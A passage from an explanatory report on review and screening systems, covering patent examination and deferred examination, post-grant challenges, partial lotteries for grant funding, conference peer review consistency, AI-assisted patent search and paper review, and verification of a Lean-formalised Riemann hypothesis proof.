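That year a Senate committee led by John Ruggles of Maine reported that many of these patents were worthless or overlapped with others, and that lawsuits over them were multiplying. Some people copied a machine on display in the patent office's model room, changed a detail, patented the result and sold the rights. A buyer could easily assume that the government had checked the invention before granting the patent. The courts could strike down a bad patent, but someone who had lost a small sum had little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

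Congress restored examination in July 1836 and gave the work to a full-time examiner in a separate Patent Office. This dealt with both earlier failures, as long as the office had enough examiners.

The Netherlands went back to registration in 1995. Under the new law, the Dutch office checks an application's form but not whether the invention qualifies for a patent (European Patent Office, 1995). The courts decide that if someone contests the patent. Inventors who want an examined patent can still apply to the European Patent Office. According to IO+'s *Threshold for new patents will rise with mandatory examination*, the Dutch government now wants to bring back examination, partly because the current system can produce wrongly granted patents.

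### Examining only on request

The Netherlands pioneered a compromise called deferred examination. From 1 January 1964, its patent office examined an application only if someone requested and paid for the examination. West Germany followed in 1968, and Japan in 1971.

By the end of 1967, the German office had nearly 280,000 pending applications, and the procedure took more than five years on average. In a 1968 article published by WIPO, now the UN's intellectual property agency, the German official Albrecht Krieger explained that extra staff alone would not solve the problem, because applications kept rising, inventions were becoming more complex, and the technical literature that examiners had to search was doubling about every ten years. Yet by various estimates, only 2–10% of inventions were ever used commercially.

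The German procedure worked as follows:

1. The applicant filed and paid 50 marks. A separate department rejected applications with obvious defects, so the examiners did not have to look at anything yet.
2. After 18 months, the office published the application. The applicant could then claim compensation from anyone who used the invention, but could not yet stop them.
3. The applicant or anyone else could request a search of earlier publications for 100 marks, or a full examination for 300.
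4. From the third year, the applicant paid an annual fee that rose over time.
5. If nobody requested an examination within seven years, or the applicant missed an annual fee, the application lapsed.

The fees encouraged applicants to drop applications for inventions that had come to nothing. The law also let a defendant sued over an unexamined application ask the court to set a deadline for requesting an examination. An applicant who missed the deadline could not pursue the claim.

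Dutch law also required applications to be published after 18 months and imposed a fee on those still pending after two years, according to the text in BIRPI's *Industrial Property* (1965). Dutch applicants, unlike German ones, had to obtain a search before requesting an examination.

### When Japan shortened the wait

Japan originally gave applicants seven years to request an examination. Competitors disliked the long uncertainty about which applications would become patents, so Japan cut the limit to three years for applications filed from October 2001. *Information Constraint of the Patent Office and Examination Quality* (Nagaoka and Yamauchi, 2017) compared applications filed in the first half of 2001 with those filed in the first half of 2002. Every row of the table except the first covers only applications from the same part of each group's queue, to make the two groups more comparable.

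| | Seven-year limit | Three-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a request for examination | 60.6% | 71.3% |
| Months from filing to the examiner's first response | 60.7 | 52.2 |
| Examined applications granted at first | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Examined applications granted after any appeal | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Refusals that applicants appealed | 18.9% | 18.8% |

About 39% of applications never needed an examination under the seven-year limit, compared with about 29% under the three-year limit. With roughly 440,000 applications a year, the difference comes to about 47,000 extra examinations, equal to nearly a quarter of the 196,000 first examinations the office carried out in 2001.

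Applicants requested more examinations because they had less time to learn what their inventions were worth. Suppose an applicant has 100 inventions, each with a 10% chance of earning $100,000, and an examination costs $3,000. At the start, every invention is worth examining because its expected earnings are $10,000. If 30 have clearly failed after three years and 60 after seven, the applicant requests 70 examinations under a three-year limit and 40 under a seven-year limit.

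The effect should be largest where the value of an invention takes longest to emerge. In *An Economic Analysis of Deferred Examination System*, Yamauchi and Nagaoka (2014) found that drug companies, whose products can take more than ten years to reach the market, requested examination of 50.3% of the applications they filed in September 2001 and 76.5% of those they filed in October. Comparing two months is a crude test, but the researchers also found a larger effect in uncertain fields over a longer period.

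The change also produced a temporary surge in examination requests. Applications filed before October 2001 kept their seven-year limit for requesting examination, as the Japan Patent Office's *Revision of the Time Limit for Submitting a Request for Examination* (2001) explained. An application from October 1997 and one from October 2001 therefore both reached their deadlines in October 2004. For the next four years, two years' worth of filings came due every year, and most applicants who wait make their request close to the deadline.

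The queue was already growing before then. Unexamined applications rose from 370,000 in 1999 to 480,000 in 2001, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Examination and Appeal/Trial in the Age of Intellectual Creation*. In late 2005 the office expected the number to exceed 800,000 by the following March, The Japan Times reported in *Japan to speed up patent exams* (2005). The office planned to hire 150 people and raise examinations from 240,000 to 290,000 a year.

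*Complementary Reforms of Patent Examination Request System in Japan*, by Yamauchi and Nagaoka, reports that examination requests rose by 83% between 1997 and 2007 while applications rose by 1%. The shorter limit was only one cause of the rise in requests, and the paper also considers changes to fees and a rule that let one application contain several claims.

Earlier examination may also have made decisions less accurate, because an examiner who starts later can use later publications that help explain how the technology developed, as well as search results from other patent offices. Nagaoka and Yamauchi conclude that the shorter limit increased wrongful refusals and, especially, wrongful grants. This conclusion depends on their statistical adjustments, since the table shows only a small rise in grants and no rise in appeals. But the shorter limit also brought in weaker applications, which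 should have lowered the grant rate if examiners had remained as accurate as before.

Postponing examination creates problems for others. A company can leave a weak application pending to discourage rivals, who cannot be sure it will fail. Opponents of deferral in the United States feared that applicants would watch the market and amend their claims to cover competitors' successful products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Examination of Patent Applications*. In Japan, rivals could force a decision by requesting the examination themselves, but they made only about 0.5% of requests. A rival who pays for an examination also resolves the uncertainty for the others, so each has reason to wait for someone else to pay.

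### Is a shallow examination rational?

The US patent office examines every application unless the applicant abandons it first. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) argued that a fairly shallow examination is sensible. Owners let nearly two thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. At most 2% of patents are litigated, and fewer than 0.2% go to trial. He estimated that owners license for royalties or sue over about 5% of patents, though he admitted that nobody knew how many were licensed.

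When examiners spent 18 hours on an application, courts still invalidated 46% of the patents whose validity they ruled on. Lemley asked what would happen if the patent office doubled those hours. He assumed this would raise the cost of a typical application from $20,000 to $30,000, deter a tenth of applications and prevent a tenth of patents.

| Annual cost | Current examination | Doubled examination time |
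|---|---|---|
| Applying for patents | $4.33 billion | $5.85 billion |
| Lawsuits and licensing | $2.62 billion | $2.36 billion |
| Total | $6.95 billion | $8.21 billion |

Society would spend $1.52 billion more on applications to save $262 million on disputes. The extra hours of review would break even only if they prevented 58% of the spending on disputes. Lemley found that even catching every patent a court would later reject would save only $1.21 billion. He concluded that the money would do more good if courts used it to study the few patents that people fight over.

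Frakes and Wasserman, whose study of promoted examiners showed that examiners grant more patents when they have less time, reached the opposite conclusion in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019). According to Jotwell, Lemley had only rough guesses for some of his figures, while Frakes and Wasserman had data from individual applications. They also count savings in the cost of applying, whereas Lemley expected that cost to rise, and they find that the total savings exceed the $660 million cost.

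The two sides disagree about costs as well as benefits. Lemley's estimate of an extra $10,000 for 18 hours of examination comes to about $560 an hour, because he expects applicants' lawyers to have more objections to answer. Frakes and Wasserman predict that the grant rate would fall 19 points from an average of 68%, which would remove 28% of patents. If those patents were as likely as others to lead to disputes, the saving would be about $730 million on Lemley's figures, which is more than Frakes and Wasserman's cost estimate but less than half of Lemley's. A ten-point fall would save about $385 million, less than either cost estimate.

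Frakes and Wasserman have better evidence on how examiners respond to extra time, so Lemley probably underestimated its benefit. Both calculations also leave out products that companies give up because of a bad patent without ever being sued, which strengthens the case for more examination. But there is still a limit to how much examination makes sense, as Lemley argued. At 1,000 hours per application, which he compares to a full trial, the 275,000 applications a year in his example would need about 150,000 examiners.

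### Challenging a patent after the grant

If the patent office lets bad patents through, someone has to be able to remove them later at a reasonable cost. A US trial is a poor way to do this. In Lemley's figures, the median cost through trial and appeal was $1.5 million for each side. The challenger must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the patent is invalid, a high standard that favours the owner.

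In 1999 Congress created a cheaper way to challenge a patent by letting competitors take part in its re-examination at the patent office. Lemley reports that almost nobody used it, because a challenger gave up the right to contest the patent's validity in court.

A 2011 law replaced this with inter partes review, which attracted well over 1,000 petitions in most years. A challenger can ask the patent office to cancel claims that earlier patents or publications show to be old or obvious. If the office takes the case, three administrative judges normally decide it within a year, and the challenger only has to show that the claims are more likely than not invalid. The law also introduced post-grant review, which allows a wider range of objections but only in the first nine months after a patent is granted. Few companies use it, probably because they seldom know so early which patents will matter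 to them.

The director of the patent office can refuse to open an inter partes review even when the challenger has a strong case, and courts can rarely overturn the refusal. In 2020 the office explained when it would refuse a review because a court was likely to hold a trial first. It limited such refusals in 2022, then lifted those limits in February 2025. Later that year it also began refusing some challenges because the patent had been in force for years, often more than six, so its owner could expect it to stand.

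In October 2025 the director, John Squires, took over from panels of judges in deciding whether to open each case. The office also proposed making challengers promise not to raise the same kinds of objections in court, and refusing cases in which another tribunal had already upheld the claims or would probably rule first.

Patent owners reasonably complain about repeated challenges. An owner that has won in court may have to defend the same patent again at the patent office, and the uncertainty makes it harder to invest in the invention. But refusing challenges to older patents conflicts with the argument for a shallow first examination. A company may have no reason to study a patent until the patent's owner sues it, which can happen ten years after the grant. If the office then refuses to review the patent, the company has to pay for a trial, accept a licence or ask for a re-examination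 in which it can take little part.

### The current American backlog

The US patent office (USPTO, 2026) reports that its number of unexamined applications fell 7%, from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 on 6 April 2026, but the backlog was still larger than in 2009. For the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had issued more first decisions so far that financial year than the office had received applications. The office expected the backlog to keep falling for the rest of that year.

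Three days later the USPTO started a one-year pilot, the PCT Informed Examination Request programme (PIER), which requires some applicants to confirm that they still want an examination. The pilot covers selected applications filed through an international system, under which a patent office has already searched for earlier inventions. Barnes & Thornburg's *USPTO PIER Pilot Program Targets PCT Backlog* (2026) explains that the office is more likely to select applications in fields with long waits, or where the search found a document that counts against the invention. Applicants cannot opt in or out.

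A selected applicant must choose whether to go ahead, wait 12 months or abandon the application. The applicant has two months to reply and can extend this to six. Anyone who does not send a complete reply loses the application, so an applicant who misses the letter could lose the patent rights to a valuable invention.

PIER resembles deferred examination in that the application lapses if the applicant does nothing. But under the German system, applicants who dropped an invention never paid for its examination. PIER applicants have already paid the search and examination fees and get no refund if they abandon the application. Abandoning it saves only later costs, such as lawyers' fees, so some may go ahead with inventions they would have dropped to avoid the examination fee.

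A second pilot offers a refund without requiring a reply. The USPTO's *Applicant Pre-Docketing Notice pilot program* (2026) describes a notice that applicants receive about three months before examination is due to start. Those who then abandon the application may recover the search fee and any charges for extra claims. This protects applicants who miss the notice, but it will probably remove fewer unwanted applications than the first pilot, because applications stay in the queue if their owners do nothing.

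### Preprints and later criticism

Preprint servers also post papers after a light check and leave most of the criticism to readers. Readers can find errors quickly when a result attracts attention. In July 2023 a Korean team posted preprints claiming that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the result, and within about a month most had concluded the claim was wrong.

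Criticism sometimes comes too late. In November 2020 a preprint reported that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, greatly reduced deaths from Covid. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021, after a student found copied text and signs of unreliable data. By then, other researchers had included it in analyses that combined several trials, and doctors had been prescribing the drug. Most preprints don't get this attention, so a lack of criticism is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

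### Conditions for postponing review

Postponing review reduces the work only if most items never matter and the people who submit them have reason to drop those that don't. In Japan, applicants could wait up to seven years before requesting examination, but they still requested it for about 60% of their applications, far more than the 2–10% of inventions that German estimates suggested were ever used. An examination can be worth its fee even if the invention will probably fail. A higher fee would remove more applications, but it would also deter inventors with less money, as submission fees do.

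Any harm done before the review must be small or reversible. A court can order a company to pay damages for enforcing a bad contract, but a patient who took an ineffective drug cannot get the lost time back. Users should also be able to see that nobody has reviewed the item yet. The German office published unexamined applications as applications, while the US government before 1836 gave unexamined inventions the same title as examined ones.

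As with hurried review, someone must also have a motive and the means to challenge the item. Suppose a bad patent costs each of ten companies $200,000, and challenging it costs $500,000. Together they would save $1.5 million by getting rid of it, but no company would gain by paying for the challenge alone. The companies could share the cost, or the patent office could lower it. If neither happens, the patent will probably survive even though all ten companies know it is bad.

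## Drawing lots among close candidates

Unlike a patent office, a conference or grant agency with a fixed number of places cannot put off its decisions. It has to set a cutoff, and its reviewers may spend hours arguing about items near it. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak items and sometimes accept the clearly strong ones, and a random draw decides among the rest. Whether this makes the selection much worse depends on how reliably the reviewers would have chosen among the items near the cutoff.

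### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS organizers tested the reliability of the conference's peer review by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those from 2021.

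| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 74% | 77% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Rejections were more stable. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

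The evidence is mixed on whether committees agree about the best papers. The 2021 committees chose six of these papers for talks, the highest honour, and the other committee accepted all six, though only as posters. But of the 48 choices they made for the next honour, a "spotlight", the other committee rejected the paper in 26. Chairs award these honours partly for broad interest, so a spotlight is an imperfect sign of quality. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, papers in the top 0.5% get in 98% of the time and papers in the bottom half 5% of the time. Papers ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, just above the cutoff, get in 51% of the time.

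Neither experiment shows which committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence checked the 2014 papers' citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but significant one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which would lower the correlation, but the result fits the view that reviewers spot weak papers better than they rank strong ones.

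The committees also disagreed on some papers that were not close calls. When the 2021 organizers asked senior reviewers about papers the committees had disagreed on, 48% of the responses called the paper borderline, while 45% stood by their own committee's decision. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Drawing lots is reasonable for borderline papers, but a missed error calls for more careful review.

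### How a partial lottery works

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that grant agencies use peer review to identify the best proposals and then draw lots among them. Suppose an agency has 100 proposals and money for 20:

1. Reviewers check each proposal for soundness and reject 50.
2. They agree that eight are clearly the best, and the agency funds those.
3. The other 42 go into a draw for the remaining 12 grants, so each has a 29% chance.
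4. The agency tells the 30 unlucky applicants that their proposals were good enough to fund.

Some funders skip the second step and draw among everything that passes.

| Funder | Clear winners | Who enters the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Health Research Council of New Zealand (Explorer Grants) | None | All proposals that pass the screen |
| British Academy (small grants) | None | All proposals that pass the screen |
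| Swiss National Science Foundation | Funded directly | Proposals too close to the cutoff to rank reliably |
| Volkswagen Foundation ("Experiment!" grants) | A jury picks 15 to 20 a round | All fundable proposals, including the jury's picks |
| UK Natural Environment Research Council | Funded directly | The next band down |

The Swiss foundation uses a statistical model to estimate each proposal's rank and a range of uncertainty around it. If that range includes the cutoff, the proposal goes into the draw. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) explains that the foundation started with a narrow range, which has a 50% chance of containing the true rank, because lotteries are controversial. A wider range would send more proposals to the draw.

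The Volkswagen Foundation normally drew as many winners by lot as its jury had picked, so the jury's choices can be compared with chance. In the first draw, in 2017, the foundation shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. The jury approved 17, and 85 went into the lottery. According to Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, 60% of grantees in both groups went on to publish. However, each group received at most 20 grants per round, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in quality.

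### Applicants, diversity and reviewers' time

Women received one in six "Experiment!" grants before the draw began. Afterwards they received one in four, which matched their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the rise to early-career researchers, who did better in the draw and are more often women.

The British Academy, which gives grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences, has seen a larger change in who applies. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% after the draw began in 2022, to more than 1,100 in a round. The share from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. The draw seems to have encouraged more people to apply without doing much to close the two-point gap between this group's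 share of applications and its share of awards.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships that did not switch. They too found a disproportionate rise in Asian and British Asian applicants, and estimated an overall increase of about 500 applicants a year.

This growth makes it harder to save reviewers' time. With 70% more applications, assessors have to spend at least 41% less time on each for their total work to fall. This is possible because a pass-or-fail judgment is quicker than a ranking. The Academy's partners say the burden has fallen but have published no figures.

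The most careful evaluation comes from the UK Natural Environment Research Council, which introduced a draw in 2023. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025), by the council's parent body, compares the new scheme with its predecessors. White applicants' success rate had been about 16 percentage points higher than other applicants', and the gap fell to about nine. A more typical draw would have left it at about 12, so some of the fall was luck. A companion summary by UKRI (2025) reports 112 awards from 606 applications and finds that the gaps between groups roughly halved, which is within the range of chance. The council changed other rules at the same time.

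The draw could not have removed these gaps, because they mostly arose earlier, when panels sorted proposals into bands. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have changed little.

### Why contests waste effort

Reviewing is a small part of the cost of a grant competition. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, cite an Australian estimate that applicants bear 85% of the cost and reviewing accounts for 10%. Researchers report spending 25 to 50 days on a proposal. If 10% to 25% of proposals succeed, applicants together spend 100 to 500 days writing for each project funded.

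In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2018) explain why competition drives up this effort. The funder wants good research ideas and has little use for the proposals themselves. But each applicant gains by writing a stronger proposal than the others, and keeps working on it as long as the better odds are worth the lost research time. When grants are scarce, applicants with good ideas compete with one another, and the effort needed to win approaches the value of the grant.

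In a lottery, applicants compete for a ticket. If 45 qualify for 15 grants, a ticket is worth a third of a grant, so they have less reason to polish their proposals. The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's formulas to 100 researchers with ideas of different value, where the best possible idea is worth 100. It assumes that reviewers rank proposals perfectly. "Wasted effort" is the research that all applicants give up to write proposals, minus the third of it they recover by sharpening their ideas.

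| Competition | Average value of a funded project | Wasted effort per funded project | Net gain per funded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for 45 grants | 66 | 38 | 28 |
| Contest for 15 grants | 81 | 63 | 18 |
| 45 qualify, draw for 15 grants | 66 | 38 | 28 |

The draw funds weaker projects than the contest for 15 grants, but applicants waste so much less effort that science gains more. In the model, the net gain per grant depends only on how many people qualify for the draw, not on how many win.

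Gross and Bergstrom chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data. When reviewers make mistakes, contests waste less than the table suggests, because extra polish improves an applicant's odds by less. Contests waste more if a grant also brings promotion, because applicants then work harder on their proposals without making the funded science any better. In that case, a contest with few grants can do science more harm than good. The model also assumes a fixed pool of ideas, whereas the British Academy's draw attracted many more applicants.

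Shortening the application form may not reduce the time researchers spend applying. After an Australian funder halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts that applicants' effort depends on the prize and the odds of winning it, whatever the format.

A German foundation for innovation in higher education saves effort by holding the draw before any review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied its 2024 round. Applicants submitted 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers then chose 152 of the 461 proposals submitted. Luebber and colleagues estimate the total cost at €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if the foundation had asked for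 full proposals from the start.

The saving is probably smaller than that. The estimate relies on applicants' own predictions of whether they would have written a full proposal, and many might have given up once they learned that only 2.5% would succeed. Applicants and their collaborators also reported spending about 11 hours on each short outline, or some 65,000 hours in total, about twice the total for the full proposals.

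### Lost information, lost trust and extra tickets

A draw can reject a proposal that reviewers had correctly judged to be better. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects to drawing among all proposals above a threshold, because a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. Funding the clear winners before the draw prevents the worst of these cases. A funder can also draw only among proposals whose ranges of uncertainty overlap, as the Swiss foundation does.

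Fixed bands have another weakness. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested two existing designs on real conference scores and found that changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They suggest letting the chance rise gradually with the score:

chance of selection = slope × score + constant,

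with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 as 1. The funder chooses the slope, and the constant makes the chances add up to the number of grants. With a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, a score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance, a score of 0.7 gives 80%, and anything from 0.8 up is certain to win. A steeper slope makes more use of the scores but gives each reviewer more influence over the result. Ordinary ranking is less stable than any of these designs, since one point at the cutoff can move a proposal from certain rejection to certain success.

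Lotteries may also reduce public trust in an agency. Casadevall and Fang observe in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* (2016) that government agencies are reluctant to admit that peer review cannot rank proposals reliably. At a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022, critics warned that selection would become arbitrary.

Applicants seem to accept a draw more readily when experts have screened the proposals first. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that most applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants agreed with random selection and that the Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints. In *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025), the British Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said unsuccessful applicants could tell their universities they had passed the quality test. In the German scheme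 that drew lots before review, applicants were evenly split overall, but only 35% thought it fairer than a conventional competition.

Finally, a lottery encourages people to enter more proposals. In a ranking, a researcher's third-best proposal rarely wins if the best one fails. But if each qualifying proposal has a 30% chance in a draw, a researcher with three has a 66% chance of at least one grant. A cap on entries per person removes this incentive. The British Academy's *Small Research Grants FAQs 2025 2026* (2025) allow each person one application per round, including any as a co-applicant.

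### When a wrong draw does little harm

Reviewers need to remove unsound items reliably before a lottery, because the draw won't filter out any they miss. In the first example of this report, reviewers passed 180 sound items and 80 unsound ones. If an agency drew 100 winners from those 260, about 31 would be unsound. If reviewers had ranked the items instead, they might have placed some of the unsound ones near the bottom.

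Entries must also be limited, because otherwise people who can produce many passable proposals will hold most of the tickets.

Lastly, a wrong draw must do little harm. If the British Academy funds the weaker of two sound projects, it loses part of the value of a £10,000 grant. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) allows the unlucky applicant to resubmit the same proposal once, although the proposal has to pass the screen again. Courts cannot use lots in this way, because each party is entitled to a decision on the merits of its own case. Patent offices do not need to, because they can grant a patent on every application that qualifies.

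## Machines as first readers and checkers

A lottery makes sense only after reviewers have removed the unsound items, which takes expert time. Institutions have begun to use machines for some of this work. A machine can find earlier documents relevant to a submission, write criticisms of it, or check that a proof is correct.

The time people need to verify a machine's results varies widely. A patent examiner can see within minutes whether a document describes the same invention. An editor judging a criticism has to read the relevant part of the paper and know the field. A formal proof takes almost no human effort to check once someone has confirmed that it proves the right thing.

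### Finding earlier inventions

In October 2025 the US patent office began a pilot in which a machine searches for earlier inventions before the examiner starts work. USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program* describes the procedure:

1. The applicant asks to take part on the day of filing.
2. An AI tool compares the application's text and technical classification with US and foreign patent documents.
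3. The office sends the applicant a list of up to ten documents, with the most relevant first.
4. The applicant can narrow the claims, postpone the examination, abandon the application for a partial refund, or ignore the list.
5. The examiner considers the listed documents along with any others the search turns up.

Few applicants joined the pilot. The office planned to accept at least 1,600 applications, then doubled the target to 3,200 in March 2026 and waived the fee. By 16 April it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The office extended the deadline to 1 June to gather more information (USPTO, 2026). The pilot has since closed. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, a law firm's commentary, notes that little information has appeared since then and suggests that interest was lacking.

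Applicants had some reason to stay away, because the list goes into the application's file. That file becomes public when the office publishes the application, and a rival could later use the list to look for weaknesses in the patent.

The only account of the results is an anonymous patent attorney's comment under the IPWatchdog article, which called three of the ten documents barely relevant and the other seven irrelevant. One complaint is weak evidence, but the US government's auditor found that nearly half of examiners were dissatisfied with their search tools and that the available AI tools prolonged examinations, according to Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025). The audit itself, GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), also found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of its 14 pilots in a way that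 could guide their expansion.

Irrelevant documents waste a little of an examiner's time. Ten of them, at ten minutes each, would take up about 9% of the average 19 hours for an application. A missing document can do more harm, because an examiner who trusts the list may search less and grant a bad patent. The lawyers at OBWB suspect that some examiners already rely too heavily on ranked lists, because they see more objections that combine five or more documents to argue that an invention was obvious, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

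The office nevertheless plans to do more with AI. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said giving examiners AI agents could shorten the process to a year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

### One AI review for every paper

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) received more than 30,000 submissions, twice as many as the year before. It recruited over 28,000 people to review them and also gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review.

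In the system described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. All the reviews were ready within a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

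Each AI review was clearly labeled, gave no score, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. It did not replace a human reviewer, so the pilot could show whether people found the AI reviews useful but not whether using them would save work.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse on the other three, which were overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Many also found them too long.

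These ratings probably overstate the AI's lead. Responding was voluntary, and authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors probably judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, because many have just had a paper rejected, and this would lower the average for human reviews more than the average for AI reviews. However, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the mix of respondents doesn't explain the whole difference.

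Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. About half thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught, and almost as many thought it had found something a human would have struggled to notice.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single prompt asking the model for a review.

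| Kind of planted error | Caught by single prompt | Caught by full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments and evidence | 52% | 75% |
| Argument | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system was best at finding technical errors and worst at finding errors about a paper's significance. But another OpenAI model planted the errors, so they may not resemble researchers' mistakes. The test also did not penalise false criticisms, which favours a reviewer that criticises everything.

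### How good are the individual criticisms?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues did count false criticisms in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with the original referees' reports, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts with access to the code and supplementary files. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The table counts a criticism as fully useful if it passed all three tests.

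| Reviewer | Correct | Fully useful | Number fully useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92% | 48% | 544 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% | 236 |
| Worst human on each paper | 79% | 36% | 244 |

The percentages are averages across papers. The last column counts some criticisms twice, because two scientists scored 27 of the papers.

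All three models made more mistakes than the best human, but more of their correct criticisms were important. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully useful criticisms than the best human, while the other two models' leads could be due to chance.

The percentages make the models look better than the totals do. Each model was limited to five criticisms per paper, which favored leaving out minor ones, while human referees averaged almost nine and often included small corrections. The best human made about twice as many fully useful criticisms as any model. But the scientists picked the best human after reading the reports, and an editor cannot know in advance who that will be.

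The AI reviewers were especially good at tedious checks. One compared a physics paper's main equation and algorithm with the code and found that the equation was ambiguous and did not clearly match the algorithm. The scientist who scored it admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long.

The most common complaint was that the models did not know what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at the CERN laboratory normally keep internal. The models also claimed that things were missing when they were not. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-pollution study had failed to correct a known bias, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to the correction.

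The AI reviewers also repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human does. But a single AI reviewer can add a good deal to a human panel, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

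Newer models did not clearly do better when Kim and colleagues scored them automatically. GPT-5.4 made fewer poor criticisms than GPT-5.2 but also found fewer of the problems that human referees had raised.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody has to read

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

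At one line a second, reading it would take more than six months without a break. Yet volunteers confirmed it within a day. They relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier for checking AI-written proofs, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) recounts. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

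1. **Is the formal statement right?** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
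4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Lean also lets an author add assumptions, so someone could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude's help, which matters little because anyone can repeat them without Claude. One of the independent checkers took only 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

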